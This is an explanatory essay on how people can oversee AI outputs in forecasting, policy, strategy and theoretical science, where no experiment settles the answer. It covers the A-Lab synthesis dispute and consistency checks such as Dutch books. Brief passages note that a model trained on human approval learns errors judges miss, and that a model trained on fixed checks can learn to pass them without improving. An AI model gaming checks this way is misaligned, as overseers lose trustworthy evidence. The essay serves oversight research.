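# Overseeing machine claims in fields where no experiment can settle them

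## What an experiment settles, and four kinds of claim that lack one

AI systems now produce economic forecasts, policy analyses, business plans and scientific papers. Oversight means deciding how far to believe or act on a machine's output, and correcting the machine when it is wrong. It is easiest when the overseer can check the output against the ground truth, which is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone can find it. For example, a programmer can run a sorting function that a machine wrote, and a chemist can follow a machine's recipe and examine what comes out of the furnace.

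The chemist's examination also helps if a colleague disputes the result, because both can look at the same measurement and neither can change it by arguing. An experimental arbiter is a physical test whose result both sides accept as bearing on their dispute and neither side controls. Many questions that people ask AI systems have no such arbiter. The reasons differ from field to field, and the differences matter because a method that works when the answer comes late may be useless when it never comes. A recent dispute in materials chemistry did have an arbiter, but much remained open to argument.

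### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days of continuous work. The team chose the targets from the Materials Project, a database of crystal structures, picking ones that existed there only as quantum-mechanical calculations. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed the starting powders and the temperature. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and put it into an X-ray diffractometer, and other software analyzed the measurement to determine whether the target was present. The team counted a yield above 50% as success. As far as the team knew, 52 of the 58 targets had no previously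 reported synthesis.

The decision rested on comparing a measured X-ray curve with a calculated one. A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms, and X-rays of wavelength λ that bounce off parallel layers a distance *d* apart reinforce one another only at angles θ where 2*d* sin θ equals λ or a whole multiple of it. A powdered crystal therefore produces a curve with sharp peaks. Their positions depend on the distances between the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. Given a predicted structure, a program can calculate the peaks in advance. It then adjusts what the prediction leaves open (the exact dimensions of the repeating unit, the share of each compound in the mixture, the shape of the peaks, and the background signal) until the calculated curve fits the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists call this procedure Rietveld refinement. A close match supports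 the structure, while a missing expected peak or a measured peak that the model can't account for counts against it.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media soon after the paper came out (Chemistry World, 2024). Leslie Schoop of Princeton University joined him, and their group posted a full critique, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis*, on 8 January 2024. *PRX Energy* published a version that March, in which Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 compounds, the 41 plus two that A-Lab's makers had obtained with human help. They counted 36 as claimed full successes and found at least one fault in the analysis of 35. The fit was too poor to prove anything in 18 cases, and the compound was already on record in three.

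The most common fault, in 24 of the 36, concerned atomic order. In an ordered crystal of magnesium and nickel, each metal has its own set of places, while in a disordered one the two metals share the same places at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered versions, because the calculations cannot handle a fraction of an atom. Furnaces often produce the disordered version, which in many cases chemists had described years earlier. For Mg₃NiO₄, the predicted ordered crystal should show an extra peak near 21.1° on the instrument's scale. The measured pattern lacks this peak and agrees well with a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for decades. Leeman and colleagues accepted three of the 43 compounds as correctly made, found all three in earlier literature, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered nothing new.

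Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab team, had already replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with additional data. He conceded that a human could refine the patterns better, and said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. The formal answer took much longer. According to *自主科學發現的時代* (2026), a Chinese-language book on autonomous science, *Nature* published it on 19 January 2026. There Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, report that they refined the patterns again by hand and that reviewers checked the work. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. They dropped one further compound, which had been in the software's training data by mistake. As for novelty, they had meant that the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". (The 36 confirmed compounds are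 not the 36 that Leeman and colleagues had counted; the number is a coincidence.)

The critics won the argument about novelty, mainly because of earlier literature, with diffraction as supporting evidence. Another group had made one of the A-Lab compounds, Ba₆Ta₂Na₂V₂O₁₇, in 2003, as an abstract indexed by QxMD notes, though that group had not worked out its structure in detail. The argument about identity is less settled. In the corrected article, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), the team counts a synthesis as successful if it yields the target in ordered or partly disordered form. By that rule, Mg₃NiO₄, which the team obtained after regrinding the powder by hand, is still a success. Leeman and colleagues reject the rule because disorder changes a material's magnetic and electrical behaviour. Both sides fitted the same diffraction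 pattern with a disordered structure, but they still disagree about which claim the pattern had to support.

### What made the measurement an arbiter

The A-Lab team and its critics shared a test because both accepted the diffraction patterns as evidence. When the team reconsidered its claims, it went back to the patterns the robots had originally recorded, which the critics had also used.

It was also independent of the claimant, but only up to a point. The atoms in the powder fix the angles of the peaks, and no one at Berkeley could change them. But A-Lab used its own software to interpret the peaks and judge whether it had succeeded, and Leeman and colleagues trace much of the trouble to this step. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University whom Chemistry World consulted, similarly said that many of the patterns from different products were identical and that the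 software mistook a change in composition for a new compound. An overseer who accepted the software's interpretation along with the measurement would have had no independent check.

A test must also be able to tell the rival claims apart, and diffraction could do this for some compounds but not others. The missing peak at 21.1° distinguishes the two versions of Mg₃NiO₄. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the distinguishing peak is at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans began at 10°, so the robots never recorded it. For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the predicted compound and a known one have almost the same calculated pattern, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays nearly alike. More careful work with the same instrument would not help, so a chemist would have to use another technique.

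The test could also be repeated. Leeman and colleagues didn't have the A-Lab team's original data files, so they used a digitising program to recover the curves from published images. They refined the curves again in the software that A-Lab had used, and warned that their own fits were not definitive. Anyone with a furnace can go further and make the powder again. The same kind of check has since worked on MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft. MatterGen had proposed a supposedly novel compound, TaCr₂O₆, which chemists then synthesised in disordered form. In *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) used crystallography to identify the product as a compound that was reported in 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

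Finally, the answer came in time to be of use. One scan took eight minutes, and the full critique appeared 40 days after the original paper. The correction took nearly 26 months, but most of that delay did not come from the instrument. A laboratory considering relying on one of the 41 compounds could have read the critique, or measured a sample itself, long before *Nature* amended the record.

But the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist can never test a single hypothesis by experiment, only a whole group of them, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not which member. For example, as Leeman and colleagues describe it, a Rietveld refinement immediately tests whether the structure loaded into the software, together with the assumed peak shapes and background, fits the data. The test also depends on earlier assumptions. Szymanski and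 colleagues explain in the supplement to their article that the usual quantum-mechanical calculation makes chemical bonds too weak, so they corrected the computed dimensions before making any comparison. The operator also has to choose which known compounds to try as alternatives, and a program that never tries the disordered version will never find that it fits better. Leeman and colleagues insist that no single number for the quality of a fit can show that a structure is even approximately right.

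Despite Duhem's point, experiments can still help settle disagreements in chemistry, because chemists can test the background assumptions separately. They can measure the composition of the sample by another method, or grow a single crystal and get a much less ambiguous pattern from it. These tests take time and money, and it takes judgement to see that they are needed. Chemistry therefore differs from economics or strategy in degree. A determined sceptic can usually find one more measurement that bears on a disagreement in chemistry, but often cannot in the fields below.

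### Economic forecasts

Suppose that in October 2026 an analyst asks a language model whether a recession will begin in the United States before the end of 2027, and the model answers 30%. The question has a correct answer, which a recognised committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research announces, but the analyst doesn't have it when making a decision. Forecasters use the word "resolution" for the moment when the answer to a question becomes known and the forecast can be scored. Here, resolution may come well after December 2027, because the committee waits for the data to settle. It announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. That is too late for a firm that wants to know whether to trust the model before it hires people this winter.

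Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this delay at the centre of a model of what it costs to check a machine's work. They write the cost of verifying task *i* as

c(i) = w(S) × t(i) / S

where t(i) is the feedback latency, the time until the truth about the outcome comes out, S is the checker's accumulated experience and w(S) the wage that such experience commands. Their examples of latency run from milliseconds, for an error that a compiler reports, to years, for a venture capital investment. The cost grows with latency even if the checker spends only an hour on the task, because somebody carries the liability for an undetected error all the while. Experience lowers the cost, on the reasoning that an expert can picture how a slow process will turn out. The formula is an assumption of the model and not something the authors measured. It also has an awkward consequence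 that bears on forecasting: people build up experience by seeing how things turn out, so where outcomes take years, S is slow to grow as well.

Waiting would fix the lateness but not the second difficulty, which is that a single outcome is very weak evidence about a stated probability. The model gave a recession a 30% chance and no recession a 70% chance, so neither outcome contradicts its forecast. Suppose a rival model put the chance of a recession at 10%. If no recession comes, the evidence favours the rival by 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, and an analyst who had thought the two models equally credible should now lean to the rival by 56 to 44. If the recession does come, the evidence favours the first model by three to one, which is stronger but still far weaker than a missing diffraction peak.

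The usual measure of accuracy shows the same weakness. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event *i*, oᵢ is the outcome and N is the number of forecasts. A lower score is better. A single forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if there is no recession and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if there is one. The rival's 10% scores 0.01 or 0.81. Suppose the true chance is 30%. The first model then does better on average, scoring 0.21 against the rival's 0.25. But seven times out of ten there is no recession and the rival scores better, so an overseer who picks the winner after one question will usually pick the model with the wrong probability.

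A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Only a collection of forecasts can show this. The A-Lab critics could re-examine the same powder repeatedly, but the American economy of 2027 will happen only once, so more outcomes have to come from other years, countries or questions.

### Policy analysis

With policy the missing outcome does not arrive late. It never arrives. Suppose a state is considering a minimum wage of $17 an hour, and a model estimates that the increase would cost 12,000 jobs over two years. Statisticians write such a claim in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the number of people in work after two years if the state raises the wage, and Y(0) the number if it does not. The effect of the policy is the difference:

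effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The state either raises the wage or doesn't. With D = 1 if it does and D = 0 if it doesn't, the number that statisticians eventually count is

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0)

One of the two terms, the counterfactual, is always missing. It is what would have happened if the state had chosen differently.

Suppose the state goes ahead, and two years later 3,010,000 people are in work. The model's estimate of 12,000 lost jobs implies that the figure would have been 3,022,000 without the increase. A second model, which predicted a gain of 8,000 jobs, implies 3,002,000. Both are consistent with the count, because the count is Y(1) and the models differ in their estimates of Y(0). Better employment statistics would not show which is right. The A-Lab scan also missed the decisive data, since it began at 10° and the peak lay at 9.3°, but in this case no instrument can measure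 the missing part.

Medical researchers face the same gap for every individual patient and get round it by comparing large groups. If they randomly assign a few thousand patients to drug or placebo, the two groups resemble each other on average, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the drug's average effect. Governments can test some policies this way, for example by giving a cash benefit to randomly chosen households, but they can't do the same with a national interest rate or a trade treaty. For those, economists compare the place that acted with a similar place that did not, and assume that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. This is a background assumption of the kind Duhem described. Economists can get some evidence by checking whether the two places moved in parallel before the change, but they can't measure how employment in the state would have developed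 without the law, whereas a chemist who doubts an assumed peak shape can measure it.

An adviser's warnings get tested less as its influence grows. If the model advises against the increase and the state follows the advice, we observe only Y(0), and we have no data from the policy itself to compare with the estimate of 12,000 lost jobs.

### Long-horizon strategy

A drug company asks a model for a fifteen-year strategy. The model's plan is to sell the generic medicines business, buy two gene therapy firms, and move manufacturing to Singapore by 2032. The company follows the plan and is doing well in 2041. How much credit does the plan deserve?

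A business strategy has all the difficulties of the forecast and the policy estimate. The result will take fifteen years to arrive, and no one will see how the company would have done with its generics business intact. There is also even less repetition than in those cases. Recessions recur, and states adopt similar laws at different dates, so an analyst can at least collect imperfect comparisons. A strategy that fits one company in one market gets a single trial, during which managers will make thousands of further decisions, some of them contrary to the plan. People can even disagree about what would count as success, because the board may care about profits in 2031, or about patients, or about survival. Catalini and colleagues use business strategy as one of their examples of a task whose ground truth depends on subtle variables that are costly to measure.

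In strategy, the test is also less independent of the claim. Publishing a prediction can change how companies and their competitors behave, whereas it cannot move diffraction peaks. News of the planned sale moves the share price, and rivals who hear of the interest in gene therapy may bid for the same firms. Or suppose a model outputs a warning that a certain bank will fail within a year. If depositors read it and withdraw their money, the bank may fail even though it was sound, and the false warning comes true. If a regulator reads it first and arranges a loan, the bank survives, and a warning that was correct when the model produced it looks like a mistake. In both cases the claim partly causes the outcome, so the outcome cannot serve as an independent check on it.

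Sometimes the only available trial is too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses tasks that lack safe feedback from outcomes. Its subject is alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A developer could find out whether a very capable system is safe by giving it real power and watching, but if the system were unsafe, the developer would find out through a disaster. Similarly, a government learns for certain that its military deterrent was inadequate only by being attacked.

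### Theoretical science

Physics is the standard example of a field where experiments settle claims, but parts of it can no longer be tested. Suppose a language model is asked to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics and writes a paper proposing a new family of particles that appear at the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful accelerator in existence, reaches a little over 10⁴. No one knows how to build a machine nearly a million billion times more powerful. The claim is definite, and a test that would settle it may exist in principle, but no one judging the paper can run it.

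A test that is out of reach can later come within reach, so this too is a matter of degree. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists detected them in 2015. As with an economic forecast, the evidence came late, but here it took 99 years. Theorists also look for indirect consequences of their theories at energies that experiments can reach, and sometimes find them.

Rival theories that predict the same data are a harder case. Pilot-wave theory holds that particles have definite positions at all times and that a wave guides them. Standard quantum mechanics does without such positions. Pilot-wave theory was built to give the same statistics as the standard theory for ordinary quantum systems. If a model outputs an argument that particles really do follow definite paths, a physicist can't find out whether the conclusion is true by running experiments on those systems. The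 tin and antimony compound in the A-Lab data posed a smaller version of this problem, because two structures gave practically the same pattern. A chemist can try another technique to distinguish the structures, but no technique can distinguish two theories that agree about every possible measurement. Physicists then fall back on simplicity, or on how well a theory fits with the rest of physics, and competent physicists weigh these differently.

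### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Where no arbiter exists, people usually have to judge the output themselves, and how well they can do so varies by task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. On a crisp task, the criteria for success are clear, someone can verify the result, and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent judges may disagree about whether an output is good. One of the paper's examples of a fuzzy task is drawing out the implications of a piece of research.

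A task can be crisp even when no experiment is involved. Proving a theorem is crisp because anyone can check each step of a formal proof. A question can also sound exact without being crisp. The answer to "How many jobs will this law eliminate?" is a single number, but nobody can verify it, and economists disagree about such numbers. The recession forecast is partly crisp. Whether a recession began is fairly crisp once the committee has announced its decision, but there is still no crisp way to judge whether 30% was a reasonable estimate a year earlier.

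Fuzziness by itself does not make a task hard to oversee either. Nobody can define precisely what makes something a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses without trouble. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. An overseer can reduce random errors by averaging the judgements of more people, but a bias that the judges share remains however many are averaged, and their agreement makes it look like knowledge.

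Bowkis and colleagues offer mostly historical evidence on how often human judgement is flawed in this stronger sense. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use the episode to show that individual physicists judged badly, and that physics recovered because its hypotheses are easy to test and people kept testing them. They add that testing corrects errors less well in psychology, where it is hard to verify a hypothesis with much confidence. Economic policy and corporate strategy seem worse placed than psychology, which can at least repeat its experiments.

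The distinction also affects what a machine learns. If its developers train it on human approval, the training rewards whatever convinces the judges. On a crisp task this is mostly the correct answer, but on a hard-to-supervise task it also includes any mistakes that the judges tend not to notice.

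## Coherence checks: testing a machine's answers against one another

Suppose the analyst who got a 30% chance of a recession from a language model opens a new session and asks for the chance that no recession will begin before the end of 2027. The model answers 80%. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the model's answers add up to 110%. The analyst knows that at least one answer is wrong without waiting for a committee to date any recession, but doesn't know which answer to distrust.

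Coherence is the agreement of a set of answers with one another under rules that the true answers must obey. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned the idea into a general test. Take some questions x₁, …, xₙ and a relation P among them that a person can verify, such as "x₂ is the negation of x₁". Then find a relation Q that must hold among the correct answers whenever P holds among the questions, such as "the two probabilities add up to one". A model f is consistent under this rule if, for all questions,

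P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

It is usually hopeless to prove that a model always obeys such a rule, but a single counterexample proves that it doesn't. Software engineers use the same method, called metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output they can't work out themselves.

The check is valid only if Q follows from P. If a reworded question describes a slightly different event, two different answers may both be right. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand for this reason, and they acknowledge that a few bad ones may remain.

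### Equivalent positions in chess

Chess engines play far better than any human, so a human can't tell whether an engine has evaluated a difficult position correctly. But even a beginner knows that swapping the colours of all the pieces, along with whose turn it is, should leave the evaluation unchanged. Fluri and colleagues used rules like this to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. It rates each position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win), with 0 for a draw. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

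| Change that should not matter | Positions tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

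A gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Such gaps are rare, but some matter. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After Black made the move, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

Eight times as much search reduced the engine's failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The number of failures found also depends on how the examiner searches. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random positions with a genetic algorithm that kept altering positions to make the inconsistency worse, they found up to nine times as many large failures, though fewer small ones. An overseer who tries a few thousand random questions and finds nothing has therefore learned rather little.

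Leela still beats every human player, so a source can be occasionally inconsistent and still be the best one available. Other settings have no game results to show how good an inconsistent source is. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail and then changed its decision when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. Nobody can find out whether a suspect kept in jail would have committed a crime if released, the same missing counterfactual as in policy analysis, but the two decisions in each of these cases can't both be right.

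### Dutch books

Probabilities have to obey many rules, and checking the rules one by one is slow. A quicker method is to treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.51. That person would pay $1.02 for two tickets that together pay exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a Dutch book.

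The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about such bets in 1937. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states it for a finite list of events: no Dutch book exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of them. This is useful to an overseer because if the stated numbers break any rule of probability, some combination of bets is sure to win against them. A search for the best combination therefore tests all the rules together.

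Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of the guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model gives to event *i*, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor stakes bᵢ on event *i*, where a negative stake is a bet against it. The measure is

ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

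The bettor chooses the stakes, and ℓ is the bettor's profit if the worst outcome then occurs. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could increase this profit indefinitely by betting more.

In Andrews and Sarkar's example, *z* is a stock's return on the next day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that *z* would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These ranges don't overlap, so their probabilities should add up to the probability of the whole range from −1 to 1. They add up to 0.7833, but the model gave the whole range 0.8167. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for $0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for $0.2722. The bettor keeps the difference of $0.0111 wherever *z* lands, because any third of a dollar collected on a narrow range is paid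 out on the wide one, and no ticket pays if *z* lands outside.

Andrews and Sarkar show that ℓ is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any single probability. Here, raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide range by 0.0111 makes the three probabilities coherent, and no smaller adjustment would.

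### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. Each model was given a stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. The researchers divided the next day's return into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions had come from different users.

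The most coherent model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. Still, the coherence and accuracy rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, a problem known as lookahead bias, which is a reason for some caution about their Brier scores.

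If the correlation holds up elsewhere, an overseer could rank models in an afternoon without knowing any outcomes. But the correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that any particular coherent answer is accurate. It could also arise because more capable models do better at both tasks.

Details unrelated to the stock made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar inserted a note in which the person asking mentioned, for example, that they had drunk coffee that morning, that their phone battery was at 70%, or that their gut feeling was a probability of about 70%. Most of the seven notes increased incoherence, in the worst cases about tenfold. The gut feeling was among the most damaging. If a hunch of 70% pulls every answer towards 70%, the probabilities given for an event and its opposite no longer add up to one.

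Little of the incoherence was random. When the researchers repeated their basic questions, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Asking for all 14 probabilities in a single session removed nearly all of the incoherence. The researchers also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits between 0.007 and 0.008. No one can score any of those forecasts before 2027, but the test already shows that some are wrong. These results cover only one type of question, and the experiments with notes and sessions used a single model, which the researchers had picked partly because it seemed unusually coherent.

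A model can be well calibrated over thousands of cases and still contradict itself about a single case. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, examined Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to return calibrated probabilities instead of text. On 160 items where exactly one of three labels applied, Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, by reading off the probability that its first word would be "yes". In 196 of 480 pairs, it rejected both a statement and its negation. When they had the model write out its probability as a number, the average violation fell from 0.293 to 0.122, so part of the incoherence comes from how the overseer extracts the answer.

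### Two routes to one probability

A forecaster can estimate the chance of an event directly, or can split the question into cases. If exactly one of the cases z must be true, the law of total probability requires the two routes to agree:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether a model's answers to the parts of a question agree with its answer to the whole. In one invented item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful (correct 85% of the time) or careless (correct 55% of the time), and the model has to infer which from short track records. For one source, a newspaper, the correct probability of being careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked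 the model for each of these probabilities separately, combined its partial answers in the same way, and compared the result with its direct answer for the overall probability. He calls the gap the residual and measures it in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to small differences near 0% and 100%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Potash tested seven current models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest residuals, averaging 0.08 and 0.12, which is less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, had the largest, at 0.37. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 tied at 0.26. GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero as he changed the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them, but Gemini's recurred on the same items whatever the wording. Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent.

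Potash had built the items, so he knew the right answers and could check whether more incoherent answers were also less accurate. They tended to be, with rank correlations between incoherence and error of 0.40 to 0.62 within each model. Direct answers with residuals above 0.5 missed the truth by 2.2 to 4.8 times as much as those with residuals of at most 0.1.

Part of this is simple arithmetic, as Potash points out. The residual can't be larger than the error of the direct answer plus the error of the combined one:

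|residual| ≤ |error of direct answer| + |error of combined answer|

A large residual therefore guarantees a large error in at least one of the two answers, but the residual can also be small when both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The residual also does not show which answer is worse. On incoherent items, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the combined answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro. An overseer who always replaced the direct answer with the combined one, or the reverse, would improve accuracy for some models and reduce it for others.

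Potash's study is a small preprint by a single author. Its main comparison uses 90 items, and the two most coherent models produced only two and four residuals above 0.5, so their error ratios mean little. Some items describe the evidence only in words such as "usually", so the measured error on those items partly reflects how a model translates such words into numbers. It is also unknown whether the correlation, found using invented newspapers with fixed reliabilities, holds for real economies.

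### Passing the checks without getting better

A developer might hope to improve a forecaster by making it coherent, since incoherent answers contain errors. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, with models that are now well out of date. They wrote ten rules, covering negations, paraphrases, "and", "or" and conditional probabilities. They measured violations of all ten on one scale with an arbitrage metric, the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market that used the model's probabilities as prices.

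Following some rules predicted accuracy much better than following others. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of the rule P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) had a correlation of 0.92 with the models' Brier scores. Violations of the negation rule had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions made from news articles, where models that followed the rule more closely tended to forecast slightly worse. General ability doesn't seem to explain all of the 0.92, because error rates on a standard knowledge exam had a correlation of only 0.55 with the same Brier scores. But Paleka and colleagues had few models to compare, and they warn that later ones may behave differently.

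They then built a patched forecaster on top of GPT-4o-mini. For each question, it generated a related one, such as the negation, asked the underlying model both, and adjusted the answers to make them consistent with each other. The patched forecaster became more consistent on the rules used to patch it, but it did not reliably improve on the other rules, and its forecasts did not become more accurate.

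Repairing incoherent probabilities guarantees a better total score, but it can worsen the one answer the user asked for. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, and the patch changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. If the event happens, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.45 to 0.405. If it doesn't happen, the sum falls from 0.65 to 0.605. But the user asked only about the event. If it happens, the squared error on that question rises from 0.09 to about 0.20, and only the answer about the negation improves. The patch doesn't add any information about which of the two original answers was nearer the truth.

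Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They call this slight evidence that consistency on one rule doesn't spread to others. A developer who trains a model on a fixed set of checks risks the same overfitting on a larger scale, because the model can learn to pass those checks until passing them is no longer informative. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random, or training an adversary to look for ones the model will fail.

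It seems easier to gain coherence by training for accuracy than the other way around. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a forecaster on how events turned out and found that its arbitrage violations fell, although they had not trained it for consistency. Greater accuracy apparently brings some coherence, but the patched forecaster shows that making a forecaster coherent need not make it accurate.

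### Identities, budgets, units and limits

Many useful rules come from outside probability. In economics, a country's output at current prices equals consumption plus investment plus government purchases plus exports minus imports. Suppose a model forecasts these components for the United States in 2027 as 21.8, 5.7, 5.4, 3.6 and 4.6 trillion dollars, and separately forecasts output of 32.6 trillion. The components give 31.9 trillion, so at least one of the six forecasts is wrong. The overseer has to know where the rule applies, because official inflation-adjusted figures don't add up exactly and the same check would flag correct forecasts of them. Another rule is that one country's exports are another's imports, so forecasts in which every country runs a trade surplus contain a mistake.

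Counterfactual claims also have to add up, even though no one will ever observe them. Take the minimum wage example, and suppose the current wage is $15. With Y(w) for employment in two years at a wage of w,

Y(17) − Y(15) = [Y(17) − Y(16)] + [Y(16) − Y(15)]

If the model estimates that going to $17 would eliminate 12,000 jobs, that going to $16 would eliminate 3,000, and that choosing $17 over $16 would eliminate another 5,000, the estimates contradict one another. Potash found a related error in questions about the effect of imposing a slow charging method on batteries. In one case DeepSeek gave the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, 0.6735, although its answers to the component questions implied 0.605. The two rates differ because the technicians had not chosen the method at random. Policy analysts make the same mistake when they compare states that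 adopted a law with states that didn't and ignore why the first group adopted it.

Andrews extends the approach to choices under a budget, which are closer to strategy. Suppose a model decides how a relief agency spends $1,000. When food parcels cost $10 and blankets $20, the model buys 20 parcels and 40 blankets. When the prices are reversed, it buys 40 parcels and 20 blankets. Each time, it could have bought the other combination for $800 and had $200 left for more goods, so no stable ranking in which more is better produces both choices. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, is the counterpart for such choices of de Finetti's theorem for probabilities. It shows that some well-behaved ranking explains a set of choices if and only if they contain no contradiction of this kind, including through longer chains of choices. An associated index gives the fraction to which the budgets must shrink before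 the contradictions disappear. The agency's purchases score 0.8, and perfect consistency scores 1. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues found averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in 2023, although the model chose between only two goods, which makes the test fairly easy.

Physicists check that the units in an equation agree. The Planck energy, the scale of the new particles in a model from the previous section, is √(ħc⁵/G), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, c is the speed of light and G is the gravitational constant. The units of these constants combine to give an energy. If the model's paper had c³ in place of c⁵, the units would be those of momentum, and a student could reject the equation without understanding the theory. But physicists also use a version with 8πG in place of G, and since 8π has no units, the check can't show which version belongs in an equation.

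Physicists also check known limits, where a new theory must agree with an established one. Einstein's formula for the energy of motion, mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), approaches Newton's ½mv² when the speed v is far below the speed of light, as it must, because Newton's formula fits the measurements at those speeds. A theory of quantum gravity likewise has to approach general relativity wherever general relativity has passed its tests. This check is stronger than comparing a machine's answers only with one another, because experiments have already confirmed one side of the comparison. Many theories still pass it, including both pilot-wave theory and standard quantum mechanics.

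### Does coherence indicate truth?

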